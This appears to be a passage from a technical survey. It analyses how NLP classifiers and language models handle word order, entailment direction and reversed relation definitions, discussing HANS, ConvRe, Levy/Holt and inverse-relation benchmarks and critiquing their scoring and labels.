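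Their scoring hides a partial improvement. ESIM's entailment answers on the adjective pairs fell from 85.6% to 66.7%, so if neutral and contradiction counted as one answer, as in HANS, its accuracy would have risen from 14.4% to 33.3%. Training on adjective pairs and testing on swaps gives a similar rise, from 3.6% to 26.9%. Either ESIM learned something about word arrangement that applies to both kinds of pair, or it became less likely to answer entailment.

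Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of transfer in more detail in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*. They considered two explanations for BERT's failure. BERT might lack the necessary grammatical knowledge, or it might have that knowledge but not learn to use it from training on MNLI. If the second explanation is right, training on a few examples of one construction should be enough to improve BERT's performance on others.

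They took sentences from MNLI, swapped the subject and object, and labelled each original and its swapped version as a neutral pair. For instance, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" does not entail "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the roughly 297,000 pairs already in their training set. The table gives BERT's percentage accuracy on HANS, averaged over many training runs.

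| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailed? | No swaps added | 405 added | 1,215 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist | The artist mentioned the senators | No | 19 | 100 | 100 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors | The doctors saw the manager | No | 41 | 81 | 89 |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw | The banker called the tourists | No | 33 | 77 | 83 |
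| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists | The presidents saw the tourists | No | 45 | 69 | 81 |
| The senators were helped by the managers | The senators helped the managers | No | 1 | 29 | 13 |
| The authors were supported by the tourists | The tourists supported the authors | Yes | 100 | 67 | 67 |
| The athlete who the judges saw called the manager | The judges saw the athlete | Yes | 98 | 74 | 76 |

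The 19% in the first row is an average over 100 runs of BERT, whereas McCoy and colleagues had reported 0%. HANS scores vary a lot between runs that differ only in their random starting point, so a single run is unreliable.

With 405 added pairs, about 0.1% of the training data, BERT got every subject–object swap right. It also improved greatly on the constructions in the next three rows, which the added pairs did not include. Its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. Min and colleagues take this as evidence that BERT already had the grammar and needed only training examples that required it. For passives, however, they think BERT's grammar may be too weak.

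A classifier could produce much of this pattern without working out who did what, if it had learned to answer non-entailment whenever a noun moves from one side of the main verb to the other. A noun changes sides in each of the first four rows. In the second row, for example, "doctors" comes after "saw" in the premise and before it in the hypothesis. Neither noun changes sides in the fifth row, the passive that BERT still gets wrong. In the last two rows, where a noun changes sides but the premise does entail the hypothesis, BERT's accuracy fell by 22 to 33 points.

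This can't be the whole explanation, because a classifier that followed the rule strictly would get all the entailed passives wrong, and BERT still got 67% of them right, perhaps because the word "by" marks them. Where no noun crosses the verb, accuracy also fell by 10 to 17 points on three other entailed constructions and rose on some non-entailed ones. For example, "The managers heard the secretary resigned" does not entail "The managers heard the secretary", and BERT's accuracy on such pairs rose from 2% to 50% with 1,215 added swaps. BERT may have learned some grammar that applies here or become less likely to answer "entailment" in general. Still, among the non-entailed constructions, BERT ended up most accurate on those in the first four rows, where a noun crosses the verb, so the transfer is weaker evidence of grammar than it first appears.

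McCoy and colleagues got similar results when they trained BERT on MNLI plus most of the HANS templates, leaving out the subject–object swaps and five others. BERT got 100% of the swaps right, but its accuracy on the entailed pairs like "The judges saw the athlete", which they had also left out, fell from 98% to 20%.

One remedy is to train on changes that preserve meaning as well. Min and colleagues also tried a mixture of swapped sentences and passives, some entailed and some not. With 405 added pairs, the mixture gave 64% accuracy on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs and 92% on the entailed ones, compared with 71% and 77% for swaps alone. The mixture loses some accuracy on the non-entailed pairs but avoids most of the drop on the entailed ones.

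### Swapping the premise and the hypothesis

Entailment is itself a relation between two texts, and it often holds in only one direction. "A dog is barking" entails "An animal is barking", but not the reverse. Contradiction is symmetric, because if A rules out B, then B rules out A.

Wang, Sun and Xing (2018), in *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?*, tested this by exchanging premise and hypothesis throughout the SNLI test set and scoring the classifiers against the original labels. A classifier that understands the sentences should do about as well as before on contradiction and neutral pairs, and much worse on entailment pairs, whose original label is usually wrong after the swap. The table gives the percentage accuracy on each label before and after the swap.

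| Classifier | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 85.6 → 8.0 | 74.0 → 58.0 | 65.9 → 58.9 |
| InferSent | 88.0 → 8.7 | 85.9 → 68.2 | 79.5 → 71.2 |
| DGA | 85.4 → 42.2 | 71.1 → 65.0 | 70.0 → 61.9 |
| ESIM | 88.4 → 32.4 | 86.1 → 70.1 | 80.1 → 72.0 |
| KIM | 89.5 → 9.5 | 84.5 → 79.6 | 78.1 → 67.5 |
| ADV | 85.4 → 86.0 | 75.1 → 64.6 | 70.5 → 50.7 |

The entailment column is weak evidence of understanding. CBOW has the lowest score after the swap, as a good classifier should, but it only averages the vectors of the words in each text and so ignores their order. It may rely on the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses. Wang and colleagues point out that these writers often used a general word like "animal" in an entailed hypothesis and a negation in a contradictory one. The swap moves the general words to the premise, so a classifier that relies on their presence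 in the hypothesis changes its answer for the wrong reason.

ADV's result is easier to interpret. ADV answered "entailment" for 85.4% of the original pairs and 86.0% of the reversed ones, so it barely used direction on these pairs. This is odd because its developers trained it to respect logical rules, and Wang and colleagues recommend further study.

The contradiction column is the most informative, because the label has to stay the same. KIM, which uses a database of synonyms and opposites, lost 4.9 points there, and InferSent lost 17.7.

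The neutral column is harder to interpret because neutral isn't symmetric. "I bought books" leaves open whether I bought five books, so the pair is neutral, but "I bought five books" entails "I bought books". Reversing any one-way entailment gives a neutral pair, so some neutral pairs become entailments when reversed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge such cases but assume they are uncommon, because for most classifiers the scores for neutral and contradiction pairs fell by similar amounts. This is a poor argument, because the drop for contradictions comes from the classifiers' mistakes, while a similar drop for neutral pairs could come from changed labels. Someone would have to relabel a sample of the reversed pairs to find out.

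### Entailments between verbs that run one way

Wang and colleagues had no labels for the reversed pairs, but the Levy/Holt dataset has them for pairs of short statements that differ only in the verb phrase. For example, "John shopped in IKEA" entails "John went to IKEA", but the reverse doesn't hold because John may have gone there for another reason. In *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference*, Li and colleagues (2022) used this dataset to test whether RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, can learn the direction of such entailments.

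Their main subset, the directional one, contains 892 one-way entailments and the same 892 pairs reversed. A classifier that measures only how closely two phrases are related gives both versions the same score and does no better than chance. To compare subsets with different shares of true entailments, Li and colleagues used a normalised score:

AUC_norm = (AUC_ξ − ξ) / (1 − ξ)

Here ξ is the precision of random guessing, and AUC_ξ is the area under the precision-recall curve, counting only the part where precision is above ξ. Random guessing gives 0% and perfect ranking gives 100%.

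RoBERTa scored 82.9% on the directional subset, higher than its 77.7% on the full dataset, but this does not show that it had learned direction. When Li and colleagues replaced every premise with the word "true", a RoBERTa classifier trained this way still scored 48.9%. That classifier received only one of the two statements, so it could not have used the direction of the relation between them.

With reversed pairs, a classifier that has learned which phrases are general can often predict the answer from the hypothesis alone. For example, "went to" is more general than "shopped in", so it is more likely to be in the hypothesis when the entailment holds and in the premise when it doesn't.

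Two further checks support the suspicion. A classifier trained on the directional subset scored only 9.9% at separating paraphrases from unrelated statements, which should be an easier task. Li and colleagues also gave the classifier each pair in both orders at once, so that it could not tell which statement was the premise. Its score for telling paraphrases from one-way entailments fell only from 26.9% to 19.8%, so knowing the order had added only about 7 points.

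Their own benchmark, BoOQA (Boolean Open QA), tests whether a method can tell if a statement is true from other news sentences about the same two entities, published within a three-day window. A program makes false statements from true ones by replacing the verb phrase with a more specific one that the news in that window does not support, such as changing "John goes to IKEA" to "John drives to IKEA". The English test set has about 58,500 statements. The table shows the methods' scores.

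| Method | Score on English BoOQA |
|---|---|
| BERT similarity, no inference training | 15.9% |
| RoBERTa, trained on all of Levy/Holt | 25.6% |
| The same, with both orders given at once | 26.2% |
| RoBERTa, trained only on paraphrases and unrelated pairs | 25.1% |
| RoBERTa, trained only on the directional subset | 15.1% |
| Entailment graphs (three versions) | 26.8% to 34.5% |

Entailment graphs are networks of verb phrases joined by one-way links. A program learns them from how phrases occur together in text. They did better than RoBERTa, although their training data was unlabelled. RoBERTa scored about the same whether or not it could tell the premise from the hypothesis, and whether or not its training data contained any one-way entailments. Li and colleagues conclude that it did not learn a usable sense of direction from Levy/Holt.

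That conclusion is sound for this training data, but BoOQA is an indirect test of direction. A method can score above chance without using direction, and needs direction mainly to reach high precision. Even the best graph is far from 100%, and the program labels some statements wrongly, though Li and colleagues estimate that at least 85% of the labels are correct.

### Where newer models stand

None of these classifiers shows what language models can do today, but training them the same way still produces the same weaknesses. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT still correctly classifies only about 10% of HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs with ordinary training, and about 55% with the best methods for removing the bias.

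Large language models that take instructions do much better. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, asked GPT-4o whether each HANS hypothesis follows from its premise, without giving it any examples. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 52% for their BERT classifier and 50% for guessing. That score covers all 30 templates, and only 1,000 of the pairs swap subject and object. GPT-4o made about 5,400 errors, so it could have got all the swap pairs right or all of them wrong. GPT-4o is several generations old, and current models probably score higher.

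Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, tested Llama 3, Mistral and a small DeepSeek model on Levy/Holt. They found that when a premise entails a hypothesis, the hypothesis usually has the more common verb. One reason is that general verbs, such as "talk", tend to be more common than specific ones, such as "whisper". The largest model, Llama 3 70B, scored 84.3 on test pairs that fit this pattern and 70.6 on pairs that don't, where the score is the area under a curve and 100 is perfect.

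Further training on inference data mostly improved performance on the pairs that fit the pattern. Llama 3 8B's score rose from 74.0 to 85.2 on these pairs and from 61.7 to 62.5 on the pairs that go against it. The second group may also be harder for other reasons, but that would not explain why the training helped so little with them.

This matters for reversal tests because exchanging the premise and hypothesis also exchanges the common verb and the rare one. A program that answers yes whenever the hypothesis has the more common verb would be right about "shopped in" and "went to" in both orders, so it would get full marks on that pair even on a metric like PPR, which requires both answers to be right. A fair test of direction needs one-way entailments in which the hypothesis has the rarer verb.

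Contradictions avoid this problem because the answer should be the same in both orders. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested large language models on mathematical statements and found that 49 contradictions were not symmetric. The paper gives the total as 495 but also as five times 93, which is 465. Either way the rate is about 10%, lower than that of the human annotators of an earlier dataset.

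Passives, the construction that gave BERT the most trouble, were still difficult for some models in 2026. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) tested how well people and language models could apply an invented verb, "blorked", in active and passive sentences. The nouns gave little or no help in guessing the verb's meaning. The models were reliably less accurate on the passive sentences, while people's accuracy did not reliably differ between the two forms. With a familiar verb, a model can use learned patterns of who usually does what to whom, but an invented verb removes most of that help.

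## Relations defined backwards: the ConvRe benchmark

*An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2023) reverses the definition of a relation, whereas the tests described so far keep the usual meaning and change something else, such as the entity marks or the wording. Its benchmark, ConvRe, uses triples such as (sword, has part, hilt), which ordinarily means that a sword has a part called a hilt. A ConvRe prompt may instead state that "(x, has part, y)" means y has a part called x. The language model must then match a triple to a sentence under that definition. The prompt contains everything the model needs, so the test does not depend on recalling facts in reverse.

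Qi and colleagues call a definition normal if (x, R, y) means xRy, and converse if it means yRx.

### Two tasks and their shortcuts

In the first task, Re2Text, the model reads a definition and a triple with one entity missing, then chooses between two sentences. One item uses the converse definition above and the triple (?, has part, hilt). The choices are to find an entity "that has a part called hilt" (A) or one "that is a part of hilt" (B).

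The missing entity is x and the hilt is y. By the definition, y has a part called x, so the missing entity is a part of the hilt and B is right.

A model could choose A by a shortcut, because A fits the ordinary meaning of the triple. But B also shares the word "part" with the name of the relation, so a model that only matches words could choose B. Qi and colleagues expect these two shortcuts to favor different answers. Their hard version rewrites B as "Find an entity that hilt contains," which keeps the meaning but removes the shared word, so both shortcuts now lead to A.

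The second task, Text2Re, goes the other way, from a sentence to a triple. Under the same definition, the sentence could be "Find an entity that has a part called hilt", with (?, has part, hilt) and (hilt, has part, ?) as the possible answers. The definition puts the whole in second place, so (hilt, has part, ?) is right, but the ordinary meaning and the wording of the sentence both favour the other triple. Changing the sentence to "Find an entity that possesses a specific component named hilt" removes the match in wording, so in Text2Re the paraphrase is easier than the original.

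### Choosing the relations

ConvRe has 17 relations and 1,240 triples, and every question has two possible answers. The triples come from six public knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as triples. Qi and colleagues usually sampled 80 triples for each relation and removed unsuitable ones by hand. Most relations still have more than 50, but the side effect relation has only eight.

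ConvRe includes only relations that meet two conditions. The relation must be asymmetric, because reversing the definition of a symmetric relation such as "neighboring country" would change nothing. It must also remain plausible when its two arguments are swapped. "Native language" was excluded because a language cannot have a person as its native language, so the entity types alone would reveal the answer.

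Some of the 17 relations seem to break the second rule. For example, a headache can be a side effect of a drug, but a drug is hardly a side effect of a headache. "Made of" and "has property" have the same problem. For these relations, the right answer under a converse definition often describes something absurd, which is another reason a model might choose the ordinary reading.

### Scores far below chance

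The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had the following accuracy on the full set when the prompt contained no worked examples (zero-shot).

| Definition and wording | Re2Text | Text2Re |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.987 | 0.936 |
| Normal, paraphrased | 0.935 | 0.953 |
| Converse | 0.227 | 0.171 (hard version) |
| Converse, paraphrased | 0.164 (hard version) | 0.144 |

Random guessing would get about half of the 1,240 questions right, or 620, and would rarely miss that number by more than 40. GPT-4 got about 203 right on the hard version of Re2Text, so always choosing the answer it rejected would score 0.836.

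A model that could not tell the whole from the part would score near 0.5, so a model that scores this low must be reliably distinguishing the two answers and choosing the wrong one. GPT-4 does this because it mostly applies the ordinary meaning of "has part", which is right under a normal definition and wrong under a converse one. Qi and colleagues give the same explanation and call this learned expectation a prior.

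A model can also score below chance by matching words, and the four Re2Text conditions help separate the two explanations. The full prompts that Qi and colleagues print for "has part" differ slightly from the hilt example. In the easier converse version, the right answer contains the word "part" and the wrong answer is a paraphrase without it. The table below compares some models with three simple rules, assuming that the other relations follow the same pattern.

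| Rule or model | Normal | Normal, paraphrased | Converse | Converse, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the given definition | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Follows the ordinary meaning | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks the answer sharing a word with the relation's name | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 0.987 | 0.935 | 0.227 | 0.164 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.835 | 0.490 | 0.590 | 0.156 |
| Flan-T5 base | 0.846 | 0.252 | 0.730 | 0.170 |
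| Claude 1.3 | 0.897 | 0.787 | 0.514 | 0.373 |

GPT-4 fits the second rule well. Flan-T5 base, a small Google model, fits the third, and GPT-3.5 Turbo looks like a mixture of the two rules. All three models score about 0.16 on the hard version, so that score alone is not enough to identify which shortcut a model is using.

The printed prompts also allow a paired comparison. The first and last conditions offer the same two answers and differ only in the definition (apart from the order of the answers), and so do the two in the middle. If p is the accuracy under the normal definition and q the accuracy under the converse one, then

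p + q − 1 = (share of pairs right under both) − (share wrong under both)

A program that ignores the definition gives the same answer both times and is right exactly once, so the result is 0. A perfect program gets 1. GPT-4 gets 0.15 for the first pair of conditions and 0.16 for the second, so the definition has a small effect on its answers. Flan-T5 base gets 0.02 and −0.02. Claude 1.3 gets 0.27 and 0.30, higher than GPT-4, although GPT-4 does better under normal definitions.

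### Larger models, lower scores

Larger models do better on most machine learning tasks. The opposite pattern is called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) includes a task, submitted by Xudong Shen, in which a model must redefine π as 462 and then give the first digit of π. The right answer is 4. The smallest model in every series did better than chance, but in more than half of the series the largest model did no better than chance. Shen hypothesized that larger models are more confident in conventional definitions, which makes those definitions harder to override.

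Qi and colleagues found a roughly similar trend for converse definitions, with some exceptions, and explain it the same way. The trend is clearest for the Flan-T5 models on the hard version of Text2Re.

| Flan-T5 model | Normal (p) | Converse, hard (q) | p + q − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.501 | 0.495 | 0.00 |
| Base | 0.512 | 0.502 | 0.01 |
| Large | 0.773 | 0.212 | −0.02 |
| XL | 0.906 | 0.178 | 0.08 |
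| XXL | 0.978 | 0.048 | 0.03 |

The small model's score of 0.495 under converse definitions is ten times the largest model's, but it also scores 0.501 under normal definitions, so it apparently cannot do the task at all. As the models grow, they get better at the ordinary reading, which raises their score under normal definitions and lowers their score under converse ones by nearly the same amount. The definition has almost no effect on their answers at any size. Inverse scaling on this task therefore comes from growing skill at the ordinary reading, which gives wrong answers to the converse questions, and not from the loss of an ability that the smaller models had.

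The trend is less regular elsewhere. In the GPT series, accuracy on the hard version of Text2Re falls from about 0.5 for the smallest models to 0.171 for GPT-4, though these models differ in training as well as size. Claude 1.3 scored 0.566 on the same test, while the smaller Claude Instant scored 0.262.

### Hints, examples and written reasoning

Qi and colleagues also tried to help the models, in one case by adding a hint that the definition might be unconventional and telling the model to watch the order of the entities. The hint raised GPT-4's accuracy from 0.164 to 0.288 on the hard version of Re2Text, but only from 0.171 to 0.184 on the hard version of Text2Re.

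They then added worked examples with other relations. To save money, they ran GPT-4 on only 328 of the triples. Its zero-shot scores on those triples are close to its zero-shot scores on the full set. All the scores below are for the hard versions.

| Help given to GPT-4 | Re2Text | Text2Re |
|---|---|---|
| Three examples | 0.229 | 0.183 |
| Six examples | 0.253 | 0.354 |
| Three examples, hint and step-by-step reasoning | 0.930 | 0.527 |

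In Re2Text, it was the reasoning that helped. In one example, (x, works for, y) is defined to mean that y works for x, and the triple is (?, works for, Anthony Fauci). In the printed reasoning, Fauci is y, so Fauci works for x, and the answer is the one in which x is the employer. A model that copies these steps replaces x and y in the definition one at a time, so the usual meaning of "works for" is less likely to determine its answer.

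The choice of examples also mattered. When their wording resembled the easier version of the task instead of the hard one, GPT-4 scored 0.704 with a hint and reasoning. Since every example had a converse definition, a model could in principle have learned to choose the opposite of the ordinary answer without using the definition. Three examples without reasoning had little effect, so models do not pick up this shortcut easily, but only a test that mixes normal and converse definitions would rule it out.

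Accuracy on Text2Re stayed at chance even with all the help. One possible reason is that the definition runs from triple to sentence. In Re2Text, a model can apply it as written. In Text2Re, the model has to work backwards, or apply the definition to both triples and compare the results.

### Direction or the definition

A model can correctly identify which way a relation runs and still fail on ConvRe because it does not apply the new definition. GPT-4 scored 0.935 or higher under normal definitions, which suggests that it could usually identify which entity was the whole and which was the part. Its low scores are therefore mainly evidence of difficulty following an unusual definition.

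Qi and colleagues defend the design by arguing that each definition has a "localized scope", meaning that it applies only within its own prompt, which leaves little doubt about the right answer. They want to know whether a model understands a custom definition or relies on patterns from its training, and they describe success as "truly following instructions". This argument supports ConvRe well as a test of following definitions, but it gives less support to the claim in their title that language models fail to understand converse relations.

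Following a supplied definition is useful in its own right. Researchers at Caltech point out that a model asked to label offensive text has already learned a concept of offensiveness in training, which may differ from the definition a platform wants to apply.

In an experiment reported in the paper's appendix, Qi and colleagues replaced the relations' names with "relation R", which has no ordinary meaning to override. GPT-4's accuracy under converse definitions rose to between 0.44 and 0.56, depending on the task and wording, while its accuracy under normal definitions stayed between 0.90 and 0.99. For the paired conditions, p + q − 1 was between about 0.10 and 0.16 with the usual names and rose to between 0.39 and 0.48 with "relation R".

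The name therefore explains much of the failure but not all of it. GPT-4 could use a definition of relation R that kept x before y, but was near chance when the definition put y first. It may also have had a more general tendency to treat the first entity in a triple as the subject of the sentence. Or it may have had trouble keeping track of x and y when their order changed, which would be a weakness in handling direction. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

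The same experiment shows why a test needs both kinds of definition. With relation R, Claude 1.3's score on the hard version of Text2Re rose 24 points to 0.857 under reversed definitions, but fell 30 points to 0.506 under normal ones. Its value of p + q − 1 went from 0.42 to 0.36, so it used the definition no more than before and only chose the other triple more often.

Results for the relation "hypernym" also support the explanation by prior meaning. A hypernym is a more general term, as animal is for dog. On the hard version of Re2Text, GPT-4 was right on 71% of the 80 hypernym triples and on only about 13% of the rest. A likely reason is that (dog, hypernym, animal) has no obvious direction in English. It could mean that dog is a hypernym of animal or that dog's hypernym is animal, so the model has a weaker ordinary reading to override.

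The same ambiguity affects a worked example in which "y is the successor of x" is given as the converse meaning of (x, successor, y), although many people would read the triple that way without being told. When a relation is named by a noun, the test designer partly chooses which reading counts as the converse.

### Redefinitions put to later models

Results on ConvRe for newer models are hard to find. The code repository, 3B-Group's *ConvRe* (2023), also supports the Llama 2, Qwen and InternLM chat models of 2023, but its page gives no scores for models newer than GPT-4. Several later studies use other kinds of redefinition.

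Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, gave new values to 15 constants and asked 19 models questions about them. The largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters) never used the old value when asked for the first digit of a constant with an unrealistic new value, such as π = −10. It did much worse on multi-step questions after the researchers replaced one constant with another of very different size. On these questions, the 8-billion-parameter model used the old value in 20% of free-form answers, the 70-billion one in 33% and the largest in 53%. With multiple-choice answers, the rates were 20%, 73% and 93%.

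The effect of multiple choice matters for ConvRe because its options always include the answer that fits the ordinary meaning. Stringli and colleagues' counts need some caution, however. They define "anchored" answers as ones that were right before the redefinition and wrong after it, but the share they report for Mistral Large on the same kind of question is 73%, which is higher than the 53% of its answers that were right beforehand.

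They also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did little better when it could reason at length before answering. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found that such reasoning can make answers worse. They altered well-known puzzles so that the answer became simple. In one, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A reasoning model changed this to "temporarily infertile" and returned to the original Fibonacci puzzle.

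Jang and colleagues separately measured whether a model had recognized the altered condition, using another model to judge the first part of its reasoning. Qwen3-32B recognized the condition more often with long reasoning than without it (96% versus 84%), but gave the right answer less often (37% versus 68%). Long reasoning did not hurt every model, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66% on the puzzles either way. The models sometimes treated the condition as a typing error, and a ConvRe definition could easily look like one too.

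The nearest later equivalent to ConvRe is in programming. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave 11 models the rules of a small programming language and asked what its programs would do. In one version, several operators exchange meanings, so that + subtracts and < means "greater than". The reversed < is a converse definition in ConvRe's sense, because a < b now means that b is less than a. Accuracy reached 90% under standard rules, and fell by as much as 40 to 60 points with altered meanings and more complex programs. Because that drop reflects changes to many operators as well as added complexity, it does not show how well the models handled the reversed < alone. In *Semantic Deception* (2025), misleading symbols for digits and operators also lowered the scores of four models, two of them reasoning models, on very simple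 sums.

*When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test in which models from late 2025 did better on short logic problems. On questions that redefined an operator or a logic gate, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro each scored 85.7% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 71.4%. These scores fit six out of seven right answers for the first two models and five out of seven for Gemini. One question defined AB as A+B, where + means "or", and asked for a simpler form of AB + A′B, where A′ means "not A". The expression is always true under that definition, but GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro answered B, which is right if AB has its usual meaning of "A and B". Claude followed the definition on that question but rejected another that gave a NAND gate the behaviour of an AND gate.

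Whether a model follows a definition can also depend on the text that comes after it. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, for 870 ordered pairs of words. If "letter" is to mean "mouse", the model should complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter". On average, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word from 0 to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word from 18% to 2%. But adding one sentence that used the ordinary word in its usual sense, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", made the ordinary word the more likely completion again.

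## Inverse relations in sentences: open language models in 2026

Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Reversing Arrows in Large Language Models*, keep the usual meaning of each relation and reverse only the question. They give a language model a sentence about two entities and ask for the relation from head to tail, then from tail to head. Each relation has a converse with its own name, such as "has part" for "part of", so the two questions have different right answers.

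They call this the first systematic study of its kind on sentences. Cho and colleagues had already swapped entities in questions to GPT-4 and two other models, but the swapped questions had no labels. In the new study, both directions have a gold label, the answer counted as correct.

### The questions

The benchmark has 27 relation labels and 5,457 sentences from two older datasets, FewRel and TekGen. FewRel consists of Wikipedia sentences with labels from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and people then checked those labels. It supplies the relations between parents and children, parts and wholes, and consecutive items in a series. TekGen adds relations such as those between a dam and its reservoir or a military unit and its commander.

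One question uses a sentence that begins "Niels Bohr and his son Aage". It asks for the relation from Aage to Niels Bohr and offers "child", "father" and "followed by". The first two are the relation and its converse, and the third is an unrelated label that a program drew at random from the rest. The program also shuffles the options. The prompts include no worked examples.

Efeoglu and Paschke vary the prompt in two further ways. They ask each question with and without a description of every option, and they use three versions of the names:

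- The original names.
- Synthetic names from an automatic anonymising tool, which turns Niels Bohr into Devin Rodriguez.
- Masks, with XXX for the head and YYY for the tail.

They tested five open models, with the following macro-F1 scores (in percent) on the original names.

| Model | FewRel, head to tail, no descriptions | FewRel, tail to head, no descriptions | TekGen, head to tail, descriptions | TekGen, tail to head, descriptions |
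|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.7 | 77.3 | 29.1 | 26.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.3 | 2.0 | 25.6 | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9 | 2.7 | 22.5 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 37.7 | 62.9 | 18.8 | 37.0 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 36.6 | 47.7 | 43.9 | 21.1 |

Guessing among three options is right a third of the time, so many of these scores are poor. No model is best throughout, and Llama's score on the same FewRel sentences triples when the question reverses the direction of the relation.

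### Comparing the two directions

Efeoglu and Paschke test whether direction matters by comparing each model's score on each relation in the two directions. They use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether scores are consistently higher in one direction. On FewRel with the original names, the mean score is 35.0 from head to tail and 54.1 from tail to head, with a p-value of about 0.00001. On TekGen, the means are 56.4 and 54.6, with a p-value of 0.75. They conclude that the effect of direction depends on the dataset.

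On TekGen, the means for the two directions are close only because some relations score much better from head to tail and others much better from tail to head. The absolute difference between the two directions averages 43.1 points, more than the 30.0 on FewRel, so the close means don't show that the models cope with direction. A model that always answers "part of" for a part and a whole scores 100% in one direction and 0% in the other. Whether this favours head to tail depends on which entity the dataset calls the head, so such gaps can cancel out across many relations.

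The FewRel gap could have the same cause. If a model gives the same one of two converse relations in both directions, its two accuracies add up to 100%. Llama's two FewRel scores in the table add up to 102 and Qwen3's to 100.5. This is only a hint, because the scores are macro-F1, not accuracy, and other patterns of answers can give the same total. The Predictive Immobility Rate would show whether the models repeat their answers, but the paper compares only totals for each relation.

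The p-values also look more precise than they are. The 70 FewRel observations come from seven relations, two kinds of prompt and five models, all using the same sentences, so they are far from independent. The paper refers to seven pairs of relations, but Efeoglu's dataset card, *Relation Extraction for Inverse Relations from FewRel*, lists four pairs with seven labels between them. Of the 160 TekGen observations, 40 are for pairs of relations that have no sentences, and the paper does not explain how a model can be scored on those.

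The means in this comparison can't be averages of the macro-F1 scores either, so they must come from another score, which the paper calls only "performance". On FewRel from head to tail, the ten macro-F1 scores for the original names average 26.1, not the reported 35.0. On TekGen, the five scores with descriptions average 27.9 and the best score without them is 38.8, so the overall average must be far below the reported 56.4.

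### Whose child is Niels Bohr?

In the printed example, the gold relation from Aage to Niels Bohr is "child", and from Niels Bohr to Aage it is "father". This makes sense if "child" is short for "is the child of". But the version of the prompt with descriptions defines "child" as "subject has object as biological, foster, and/or adoptive child", and "father" as the male parent of the subject. Under these descriptions, the answer is "father" when Aage is the subject and "child" when Niels is, so a model that follows them is marked wrong in both directions.

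The descriptions come from Wikidata, where each relation is named for what the object is to the subject. Wikidata's alternative names for these relations show how easily the two readings get mixed up. CityGraph's *child (P40)*, a copy of the Wikidata entry, lists "father of" and "parent of" as alternative names for "child", and its *father (P22)* lists "child of" and "son of" for "father". Someone who reads "child" as "child of" is therefore reading it as the relation that Wikidata calls "father".

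The benchmark probably contains other errors like this one. All the printed versions of the question, including those with descriptions, have the same gold labels. The benchmark also has 988 sentences with "child" as the head-to-tail relation, but FewRel has only 700 sentences for each relation, according to *Revisiting Few-shot Relation Classification* (2021). At least 288 must come from somewhere else, most likely from FewRel's sentences for "father" and "mother". In those sentences the head is the child, so by Wikidata's definitions the head-to-tail label should have stayed "father" or "mother".

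A step in building the benchmark could have caused this. Efeoglu and Paschke looked up each pair of entities in Wikidata and say they verified the directions there. Their printed query retrieves every relation between the two entities in either direction, but it returns the entities in the order the program supplied them, whichever way the relation runs. The result for the Bohrs would contain both "father" and "child" but not show which one starts from Aage. A later step may have recovered the direction.

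It is less clear whether relations such as "part of" are affected. If the cause was reading "child" as "child of", they should be correct, because "part of" means the same under both readings. If a program swapped the two labels everywhere, they are reversed too. A model that understood every FewRel sentence and applied the descriptions perfectly would have a macro-F1 of 100% if the Bohr example were the only mistake, about 57% if the three family labels were reversed and the other four were right, and 0% if all seven were reversed.

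*InverseRelationsBenchmark* is based on FewRel and, according to its file description, includes the head, the tail and a relation in each direction for every sentence. Comparing the head-to-tail relation with FewRel's own label for the same sentence would quickly show which labels changed. Until someone does this, a low score on these sentences is weak evidence that a model gets direction wrong.

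Reversed labels don't explain the gap between directions, though, because they would lower a careful model's score equally in both. The gap must have another cause, such as a bias toward certain answers.

Another problem is that some TekGen labels aren't converses. The benchmark pairs "cast member", which leads from a production to an actor, with "character role", described as the role the cast member plays. But the production is not the actor's role, so "character role" is the wrong label for the relation from actor to production. Efeoglu and Paschke acknowledge that not all their pairs are strict logical inverses.

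### Scores near zero in both directions

On FewRel without descriptions, Mistral and Qwen2.5 score below 3% in both directions. Guessing can't explain these scores, and because the program shuffles the options, neither can always choosing the first one. A model that ignored direction but chose between the two converse relations would get at least one direction right on each sentence.

That leaves three explanations. The models may have chosen the converse nearly every time, which would make these flipped-but-wrong pairs. If the gold labels are reversed, those answers would be right. The models may have chosen the unrelated option, though "followed by" seems an unlikely choice for a father and son. Or they may have replied in a form that the scoring program could not match to an option, such as a full sentence instead of a letter. If the program counted each unmatched reply as an extra label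 with an F1 of 0, even a model with many right answers could have a macro-F1 close to zero.

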